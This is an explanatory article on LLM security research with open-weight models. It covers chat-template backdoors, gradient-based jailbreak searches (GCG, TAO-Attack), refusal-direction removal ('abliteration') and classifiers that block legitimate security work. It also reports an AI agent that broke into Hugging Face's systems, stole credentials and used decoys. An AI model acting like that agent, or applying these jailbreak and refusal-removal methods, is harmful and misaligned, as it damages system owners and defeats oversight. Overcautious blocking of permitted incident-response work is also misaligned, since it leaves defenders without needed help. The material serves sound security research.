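# Using open-weight models and public hub datasets for security experiments on language models

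## What is on a public model hub, and what does a model download contain?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Security researchers and practitioners use these models and public datasets of attack prompts to study how language models behave and to test attacks and defences on their own machines. They usually get both from a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models and datasets. Hugging Face runs the largest one, and the Ollama library is another.

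A language model continues text. A component called the tokenizer first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The model then uses the whole sequence to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The numbers that the model uses in this calculation are called parameters, or weights, and they hold everything it has learned. Small models have about a billion parameters, and large ones have hundreds of billions or more.

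Chat models work the same way. According to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*, pre-training on a huge body of text produces a "base" model, and fine-tuning that model on text laid out as messages produces one that can hold a conversation. Developers usually also train the model to refuse certain requests during fine-tuning. The conversation is still a single sequence of tokens, with control tokens marking where each message begins and ends.

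People often call a model open source when its developer has released only the weights. In the strict sense, an open-source model also comes with its training code and enough information about the training data for someone else to study the system and rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists open-weight and Open Source AI as separate categories. With the weights alone, a tester can run a model, measure it and change it. But without the training data, the tester cannot look up whether the model was trained on a public attack dataset, or whether someone planted bad examples in the training data.

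### Inside a model repository

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, called a repository. Repositories use the version-control system Git, so the hub keeps a history of every change. A typical repository for a chat model has the following parts.

| Part | Usual file | What it does when the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | `.safetensors`, `.bin` or `.gguf` files | Supply the numbers for the calculation |
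| Configuration | `config.json` | Sets the architecture, such as the number and size of the layers |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | Turns text into token numbers and back |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, or a field in `tokenizer_config.json` | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads |
| Python code (optional) | `.py` files | Builds architectures that the standard software lacks |
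| Model card | `README.md` | Nothing; it is documentation for people |

The weights make up nearly all of the download, and their format matters for safety. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, can run code as a file loads. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative, because a safetensors file holds only a header and numbers and runs no code. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that about 44.9% still contained a pickle model in March 2025. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle. Maintainers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it, so a repository with a safetensors file can still be unsafe.

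A model depends on its chat template as well as its weights. Hugging Face's guide compares two models that different teams fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. One uses instruction tags around each user message, and the other uses a marker with the speaker's role before each turn. Either model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers. Many templates also add a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and without it a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A tester who uses the wrong format may therefore measure the effect of the formatting error. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* recommends keeping the template in only one of its two possible places, because it is unclear which template applies when a repository has two.

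A template is also a program. Most developers write theirs in Jinja2, a templating language with conditions and loops, and the software runs the template every time the model answers. Anyone who edits the template can therefore change how the model behaves without changing its weights.

GGUF, a format from August 2023 for running models locally, puts nearly all of this into one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes its layout. A short header identifies the format and its version and gives the number of entries to follow. A list of named settings comes next and includes the architecture, the tokenizer and the chat template as text. The weights fill the rest of the file. One download is enough to start a conversation, but a user who wants to read the template has to extract it from a binary file of several gigabytes or rely on a hub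 page or tool that displays it.

Few users check what a model download contains. Visitors to a repository normally see the model card, which Hugging Face displays as the front page. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* recommends that a card describe the model, its intended uses and limits, its training data and its evaluation results. But the uploader writes the card, and Hugging Face does not require one. People also look at the number of downloads, which Fogel and colleagues describe as an informal signal of safety. Popularity is weak evidence of safety, since earlier users may not have checked the model either.

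### From the developer to the user

People who run a model at home often use a quantised version rather than the file its developer published. Developers typically release weights at full precision, usually 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take about 16 gigabytes of memory, more than many laptops and graphics cards have available. Quantising them to 4 bits per parameter reduces this to about 4 gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy. Hugging Face suggests that developers publish quantised versions themselves, in a separate repository that links to the original, but Fogel and colleagues report that the ecosystem still relies heavily on third parties. In April 2026 they counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories. GGUF accounted for 89.5% of the quantised models on the site.

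Other people change what the model does. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data and produces a full new set of weights. An adapter is a cheaper way to a similar result: a small file of extra weights that the software applies on top of an unchanged base model. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the base model has a matrix of weights *W*, a LoRA adapter in its simplest form supplies two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the software computes with

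*W′ = W + BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the short side of *B* and *A* is 16, the adapter stores about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. An adapter can't be used without its base model, so *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, says publishers should state the exact base model, its revision and the chat template.

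Anyone can also permanently add the adapter's weights to the base weights and publish the result as a complete model, which the course notes call a merged model. On Hugging Face, "merge" can also mean a blend of two or more existing models. In either case the result is one set of weights, and a user can't tell what came from where without comparing it to the originals.

A single download may have been through several of these steps. For example, a company trains a model, a hobbyist fine-tunes it for programming, a second user merges the result with another model, and a third converts it to GGUF. Someone then downloads the GGUF file with one command. Everyone in the chain could have changed the weights, the settings and the template.

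A 2026 Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models built on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Roughly 180 to 210 new ones appeared each day over the first seven months of the year. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models. These figures are for repositories, not users, but they make it likely that many people run a stranger's repackaged copy.

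Hugging Face offers some help in tracing a copy to its origin. A model card can name a base model and state whether the upload is a fine-tune, adapter, quantised version or merge of it. In May 2026, Hugging Face added a switch to its model search that hides all four and shows only original base models (Hugging Face, 2026). However, uploaders supply the base-model information themselves, so it does not by itself establish provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who made an artefact (anything that a user downloads from a hub) and what has changed since. Fogel and colleagues found no mechanism that checks whether the template and other extras in a redistributed file match the originals.

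### Scale, access and ownership

Hugging Face has grown quickly. For 2025, it reported 13 million users, over 2 million public models and at least 500,000 public datasets (Hugging Face, 2026). In September 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) gave figures of more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. The hub's documentation now lists more than 3 million models and 1 million datasets. Huang's dataset figure may have been out of date, since it matches the one for 2025.

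Individuals can upload, and so can companies, universities and non-profits, which group their accounts into organisations. An author who wants some control over who downloads a model can gate it. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must then log in and share their username and email address with the author. By default they get access at once, but the author can choose to approve each request by hand. On its *Hugging Face* download page for Llama models, Meta similarly asks users to fill in a form and accept a licence, and warns that the review can take a few days. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes the same system for data.

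A model's author can withdraw access to a gated model at any time without notice, so a team that expects to repeat its tests should keep the files it used. A script that downloads a gated model needs an access token, which malicious code on the same machine could steal. The gate gives the author a list of the people who asked for the files, but it is not a safety check, and a copy that someone uploads elsewhere may have no gate.

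A model's licence sets out what users may legally do with it. Some licences allow almost anything, while others restrict commercial use, redistribution or particular purposes. The uploader picks a licence from a list or links to a custom one, and the hub displays it on the model's page. A careful user of a derivative model also reads the base model's licence, because the person who repackaged the model may have misstated the terms.

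Nvidia may soon own the hub. The chip company announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Huang, who leads Nvidia, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia hardware. The US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report relayed in late October by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The deal has not closed, but the companies still aim to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators clear it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), published on 4 December.

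### Basic terms for attacks

A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Suppose a bookshop trains a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. The model refuses when a customer asks who the murderer is. But when another customer asks for a page from the murderer's diary, the model writes one signed with the murderer's name.

**Prompt injection** is text in a model's input that makes the model follow instructions from someone other than its user or operator. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about baking bread. The page's author has included a line asking AI assistants to finish with a poem about cheese, and the assistant ends its summary with one. The model's training may allow poems about cheese, but this is still a prompt injection because the instruction came from the page's author.

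A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a model might answer in English but switch to French when a question contains the word "marmalade". Ordinary testing will probably miss this, because a tester who does not know the trigger has little reason to type it.

The **attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts that count as successful under a stated rule:

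*attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts*

An attack's success rate depends on what the tester counts as a success and on which model is attacked. If 30 of 200 attempts on the bookshop's model get it to name the murderer, the rate is 15%. Counting another 20 answers that give strong hints raises the rate to 25%, even though the model's answers are the same. Fogel and colleagues ran one attack on several models and counted a success when the answer contained a web address the attacker chose. They measured a rate of 39% on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 100% on one with 70 billion.

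## Why do security teams run open-weight models, and why do some want refusals removed?

Attack success rates are only comparable if the model stays the same between measurements. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers and answers through a website or an API (an interface for other programs). The provider can retrain the model, change the filters around it or retire it. Suppose an attack works in 30 of 200 attempts in March and, after the tester adds a defence, in 10 of 200 in April. The drop may be due to the defence or to an update that the provider never announced. Downloaded weights stay the same until their owner changes them. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, adds that nobody can take a local model away or raise its price.

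Hosted models can also disappear without warning. In June 2026, three days after the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to disable that model and the related model Mythos 5 for every user. Anthropic complied within hours, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Anyone halfway through a series of tests on Fable 5 had to stop, though the model later came back.

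Attack experiments use a lot of requests. Trying 200 prompts with 10 attack methods, five times each, takes 10,000 requests, and every defence the tester compares adds another 10,000. Hosted providers usually charge for each request and cap how many a customer can send in a given time. Testers who run an open-weight model on their own machine are limited only by the hardware.

The requests also look like misuse because they imitate it. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains that Anthropic screens queries to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. A firm that tests attacks from its everyday work account could lose access for both uses. Security teams also handle material that should not go to an outside company, such as customer records, unreleased source code or passwords recovered from an attacker's files.

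Saving money is a less reliable reason to run open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost roughly half as much to run as hosted models of similar ability. Small models are even cheaper, since a quantised one with 8 billion parameters runs on an ordinary laptop. But the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, takes at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A team that has to buy machines for it will save money only if it uses them heavily.

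Local models are also somewhat weaker. In October 2026, closed models held the top eight places on the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and open models were a few months behind. The gap matters a lot for finding difficult bugs but little for studying how a filter or a chat template works.

### What hosted providers allow

Much security work is "dual use", meaning the same request could come from a defender or an attacker. Providers deal with this partly through their terms of use and partly through classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and block some of them. Anthropic has published a detailed list of what the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 are meant to block.

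| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware, evading security software, sending stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
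| Benign | Log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false alarms |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Penetration testers break into a system with its owner's permission, and red teams act as attackers to find weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that these activities are part of normal security work, but it blocks them because the classifier receives only the request, which doesn't show who sent it or whether the system's owner agreed. The company says it will keep blocking them until it has better ways to restrict access to trusted people.

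The classifiers also have a safety margin, so they block some harmless requests that don't look clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Log analysis is on the benign list, but a classifier may still flag a log full of attack commands.

Some attacks on the model itself fall outside these rules. Anthropic does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), and it publishes its own system prompts. It also invites researchers to report jailbreaks that get past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, through a programme on the bug-reporting site HackerOne. In its draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they lacked, works on many tasks, takes little effort to use and is easy to find.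 Researchers therefore have an approved way to study jailbreaks on a hosted model, but only for the kinds of findings that Anthropic wants reported.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI offer fuller access to security professionals they have vetted. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company later announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, along with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled software without the source code. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June.

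Organisations that apply to OpenAI's programme, now part of an initiative called Daybreak, must identify themselves and describe their professional use. OpenAI may ask for more information after it grants access, and it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse. Members must still follow the usage policies. OpenAI prohibits data exfiltration, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. It has committed $10 million in API credits to teams that do defensive work.

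Anthropic's equivalent is Mythos, which Baptista and Chen of Reuters describe as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Only vetted organisations can use it. Anthropic gave an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

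Users vetted by a provider get fewer refusals, but they still use a hosted service. The provider receives their data, can change the model and decides who qualifies. Teams also have to apply, which is a problem if they discover they need access during an attack.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that an AI agent working without human direction broke into part of the company's production systems over the weekend of 11 July.

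Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the attacker got in with a malicious dataset. When Hugging Face's servers processed it, flaws in the dataset-loading code and in the handling of a configuration file let the dataset run code on one of the machines. The agent then gained control of the machine itself, collected credentials for the company's cloud services and moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked servers). It spread its work over many short-lived computing environments and kept moving the systems that controlled them. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives a later count of about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days.

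Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion from a combination of signals. Staff then had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agent had done and in what order, which credentials it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models. This meant sending the providers large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, and analysis agents built on it worked through the full log. The company says this took hours, when such work would usually take days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own servers, neither the attacker's data nor the credentials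 in it left the company.

The agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with public models, public datasets or the company's published software packages. When the company published its account, it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customer data. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to the police. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

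On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with their refusals reduced.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check, before an incident happens, a capable model that they can run themselves. The company added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and passed its experience on to the providers concerned. A few days later, Boudier (2026) published *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide to setting up such a model, on Hugging Face's site.

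Others drew a stronger conclusion. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Sacks and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who said that a company under attack can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged. The programmer Simon Willison called the case the strongest example yet of unequal access to models hurting software security.

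The case is good evidence that filters can block urgent, legitimate work, but weaker evidence of how often they do. Hugging Face did not name the hosted models it tried or say how many requests failed, and its business depends on open models. OpenAI added the company to Trusted Access for Cyber only after the intrusion, so we don't know how a vetted account would have performed. Such an account might have avoided the refusals, but using one would still have sent the credentials in the log to an outside company.

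Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs has had similar trouble. He told SC Media that he still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploit code. Shortly before the intrusion, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6. A team in Krell's position could therefore get about the same ability from a local model that no provider could retire.

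Smaller organisations may find the advice harder to follow. In the comments under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters would be enough for this kind of analysis. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. Neither comment establishes how well a smaller model would analyse 17,000 events, but a team could test one in advance on the records of an old incident.

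### Models that no longer refuse

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it. Some testers instead want a refusal-removed model, which has been altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Uploaders often label these models "uncensored" or "abliterated". Abliteration edits the weights to remove an internal signal that refusal depends on and leaves the rest of the model largely unchanged.

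A start-up named Abliteration sells a version of GLM-5.3, modified to refuse fewer requests, for offensive security work, red teaming and testing AI agents. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the company says the model keeps GLM-5.3's reasoning and programming abilities. It still does not write sexual material about children or text about self-harm. Its customers appear to be developers who find models such as Fable 5 too cautious.

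Refusals interfere with these jobs in different ways. In red teaming, a tester may have one model attack another by writing hostile messages, reading the replies and trying again. A model that refuses to write the messages can't be used for this. Someone testing an output filter needs harmful output to run through it. With an agent, the tester may want to know whether its permissions would limit the damage if the model obeyed a malicious instruction, and the test can't show this if the model refuses.

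AI companies remove safeguards for similar reasons. OpenAI evaluates its models' hacking ability without the classifiers that protect its public products, because it wants to estimate the most a model can do. With the classifiers on, a low score could mean that the model lacked the skill or that a classifier had stopped it.

A refusal-removed model is the wrong choice for other experiments, such as measuring how well the original model resists jailbreaks, because the modification removes that resistance. Some of these models also still refuse some requests. In its uploader's own tests, an abliterated GLM-5.3 refused 7.5% of harmful requests. A tester who assumes the model never refuses may mistake a refusal for a failed attack.

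### Should a public hub host them?

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is about 0.2% of the 3 million models on the site. The count misses altered models that their uploaders did not tag.

According to the copy archived by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, Hugging Face's content policy forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. These rules on cyberattacks do not mention refusal removal. Hugging Face can remove violating content or suspend the account. The policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change by late October 2026.

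The word "designed" is open to interpretation. A model that answers everything will also answer requests for malware, but its maker may not have built it for that. Hugging Face has not treated models alike even when the uploader states their purpose. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, behind a page of conditions that users must accept. Another account offered a version "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose makers said it had produced working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

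The company has also enforced its rules unevenly on image models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site that uploaders had made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the same policy.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the collection of models with refusals removed "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the finished product to everyone is different. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said that frontier capability is now available to anyone regardless of intent, and called abliterated models "certainly problematic". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was alarmed that an American company could sell dangerous capabilities with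 no oversight, 商傳媒 reported.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a refusal-removal tool called Heretic, rejects the idea that an altered model is a weapon. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine" and that what people do with the answers is a separate matter. Weidmann calls the safety training "censorship". Andy Arditi is less certain, saying, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Arditi helped show in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses, a finding that abliteration relies on.

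The harm these models can do depends partly on the skill of the underlying model. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found it close to Mythos Preview, which the company had withheld from the public as too dangerous. In one test, each model made 410 attempts to build a complete exploit for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, Vonk reports. In another test, of 100 tasks, the models tried to take full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

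The effect of removing refusals depends on how well they worked before. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.3 at rates from 64% to 100%. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic screens requests to its hosted models and a downloaded model has no such screen, but a real attacker would face the same difference. The team concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and added that defenders can benefit from the same abilities. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in the first conclusion.

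These results weaken part of the case against hosting altered copies. If simple techniques already defeat most of GLM-5.3's refusals, an abliterated version saves an attacker some trouble but adds little new ability. Anthropic's team also removed the safeguards, for about $1,200 by Vonk's account, and the model then complied with every harmful request in a set of tests. An organised criminal group or a professional red team could easily pay that. A ban on hosting altered copies would mostly affect people without the money or skill to make their own. Woodward is concerned about those people, but a ban would also shut out students and hobbyists who want the models for research.

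Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, then held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. This gave defenders a short head start, but Anthropic tested the safeguards a month after the weights came out and found them still weak.

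People also disagree about whether open-weight models can be controlled at all. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that models criminals can run privately could transform cybercrime by helping with many tasks at once. A Lawfare commentary calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments focus on better security instead.

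By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That counts against the most urgent warnings, but a month is a short time, and attacks with local models are hard to attribute because no provider has a record of the requests. Even with a log of more than 17,000 of its attacker's actions, Hugging Face could not tell which model had carried them out.

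## What do open weights show that a hosted model does not?

Abliteration requires access to a model's weights, as do several other kinds of security experiment. Users of a hosted model send text and read the reply, and some services also return how likely the model was to write each token. Someone with the full weights can follow the whole calculation, including the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much a result would change if one of the numbers behind it changed slightly.

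*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Its grey-box level can include fine-tuning and a limited view of the activations, as well as token probabilities.

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | Replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Try prompts and count how often they work |
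| Token probabilities (part of grey-box) | Also the likelihood of tokens the model could have written | Measure how close the model came to a particular reply |
| Full weights (white-box) | Also activations, gradients and the freedom to retrain | Search for attacks with gradients, train probes, plant behaviour |

Token probabilities are most useful for rare behaviour. Suppose the bookshop's model has a 2% chance of giving a certain three-token reply that names the murderer. A tester who asks 20 times and reads the answers has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. With token probabilities, the tester can calculate the 2% directly by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens, each given the ones before it. If these are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.05, the product is 0.02. The service has to report the probabilities of all three tokens, though, and a service that lists only the most likely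 few at each step may omit the third. Providers have a reason to withhold these numbers, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes evaluations more accurate, and that text-only methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. Even the specialists who test closed models before release often get only text access, and only briefly. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone can study a downloaded model for as long as they like, but without the provider's classifiers, their tests cover only the model, not the whole product.

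### Searching for attacks with gradients

With the weights, a tester can turn the search for a jailbreak into a numerical problem. The tester chooses how the reply should begin, adds some text to the request, and measures how unlikely the model is to begin that way:

*loss = −log p(chosen reply | request + added text)*

For the bookshop's model, the chosen reply might begin by agreeing to name the murderer. If the model has a 2% chance of writing those words, the loss is about 3.9, using natural logarithms. If a change to the added text raises the chance to 50%, the loss falls to about 0.7. The search is for added text that minimizes the loss.

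Trying every change would take too long. If the added text has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to swap a single token. Gradients narrow the choice. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient measures how the loss responds to small changes in those numbers. This gives an estimate for every possible swap at once:

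*change in loss ≈ gradient · (new embedding − old embedding)*

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The estimate is rough because it assumes a small change, and swapping a token is not a small change. The software therefore runs the model on a selection of promising swaps, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process. The final text is often meaningless to people.

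Zou and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Its main weakness is that the loss covers only the opening of the reply, so a model may begin as the attacker wants and then refuse or continue with something harmless. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss to address both problems. It first penalises refusals that follow the chosen opening, then penalises harmless continuations once the model reliably produces that opening. It also changes how the search picks tokens. GCG can favour a token swap because it is large, even if it points partly the wrong way, so TAO-Attack checks direction first and size second.

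Xu and colleagues compared their attack with GCG and with PAIR, which needs only text access and uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each reply. They judged success with a filter for refusal phrases, then GPT-4 Turbo, then human reviewers.

| Method | Access needed | Vicuna 7B | Llama-2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Text only | 94% | 10% | 90% |
| GCG | Full weights | 98% | 54% | 92% |
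| TAO-Attack | Full weights | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gradients made little difference on Vicuna and Mistral, where the text-only attack already worked nine times in ten, but they made a large difference on Llama-2. A tester who had only PAIR would have concluded that Llama-2 resists most attacks, even though a stronger search succeeded every time. All three models are old and small, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but a low success rate from a weak attack would be just as misleading today.

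An earlier improvement on GCG, called I-GCG, also reached 100% on these models. In a harder test where both methods started from the same fixed text, TAO-Attack succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama-2 and I-GCG on 68%. TAO-Attack also needed about half as many steps (305 against 604). When the team tested its changes separately on Llama-2, the better choice of tokens raised success from 55% to 65%. Replacing I-GCG's wording for the chosen reply with the penalty for refusals raised it to 100%, so most of the gain came from changing the attack's objective rather than from speeding up its search.

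Each step of the search took six or seven seconds and up to 36 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre graphics card, more than twice the memory a 7-billion-parameter model needs just to run. At that speed, 305 steps for a single request take roughly half an hour. The result is also specific to the model under attack, and it may or may not work on a closed model.

### The refusal direction

Gradients can produce a successful attack without explaining why the model gave in. For that, researchers look at the activations. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for that token. In Qwen2.5-7B the list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers can record the list while the model reads harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other:

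*refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests*

The result is another list of 3,584 numbers, which gives the direction from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) calculated this difference from 128 requests of each kind, at every layer and at several positions after the user's message. They used a separate set of requests to choose the most effective result. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

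"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports finding, in every model studied, a direction in the activations that affects refusal. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous. Because changing the direction changed the model's behavior, these interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation. A pattern that merely appears alongside refusals might have no influence on them.

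Removing the direction left the models' other abilities mostly intact. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a test of general knowledge, down from 79.9%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently across models, from 61.8% to 59.5% for Llama-3 70B. The test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

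Removing the direction did not eliminate all refusals, even in the original experiments. With no system prompt, the altered Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests in a standard test. With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it complied with only 22.6%. Qwen 7B was about equally compliant either way. A team that reports results for a model altered this way should therefore also report the system prompt.

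Arditi and colleagues also used the refusal direction to study jailbreak suffixes like those GCG produces. They gave a small Qwen model 128 harmful requests alone, with a suffix that worked as a jailbreak, and with random text of the same length. The activations still pointed strongly in the refusal direction with the random text, but with the jailbreak suffix they looked much like the activations for harmless requests. The jailbreak suffix also drew the attention heads that contribute most to refusal away from the request and toward the suffix itself. This is a plausible explanation of how such attacks work, but it rests on one model and one suffix.

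Later experiments confirmed the basic finding on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) repeated both interventions on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the expected effects. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the direction from OLMo-3-7B. Refusals fell from 25% of test requests to none, while the model's ability to judge right from wrong stayed about the same.

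Looking for the point in training at which the refusal direction appears requires more than the final weights. Reblitz-Richardson could do this with OLMo-3 because its developer, Ai2, also publishes versions of the model from different stages of training. The base model had only a weak precursor, whose similarity to the later direction was 0.155 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In this model, at least, refusal is mostly added late in training, which may help explain why people can remove it without much damage to the rest of the model.

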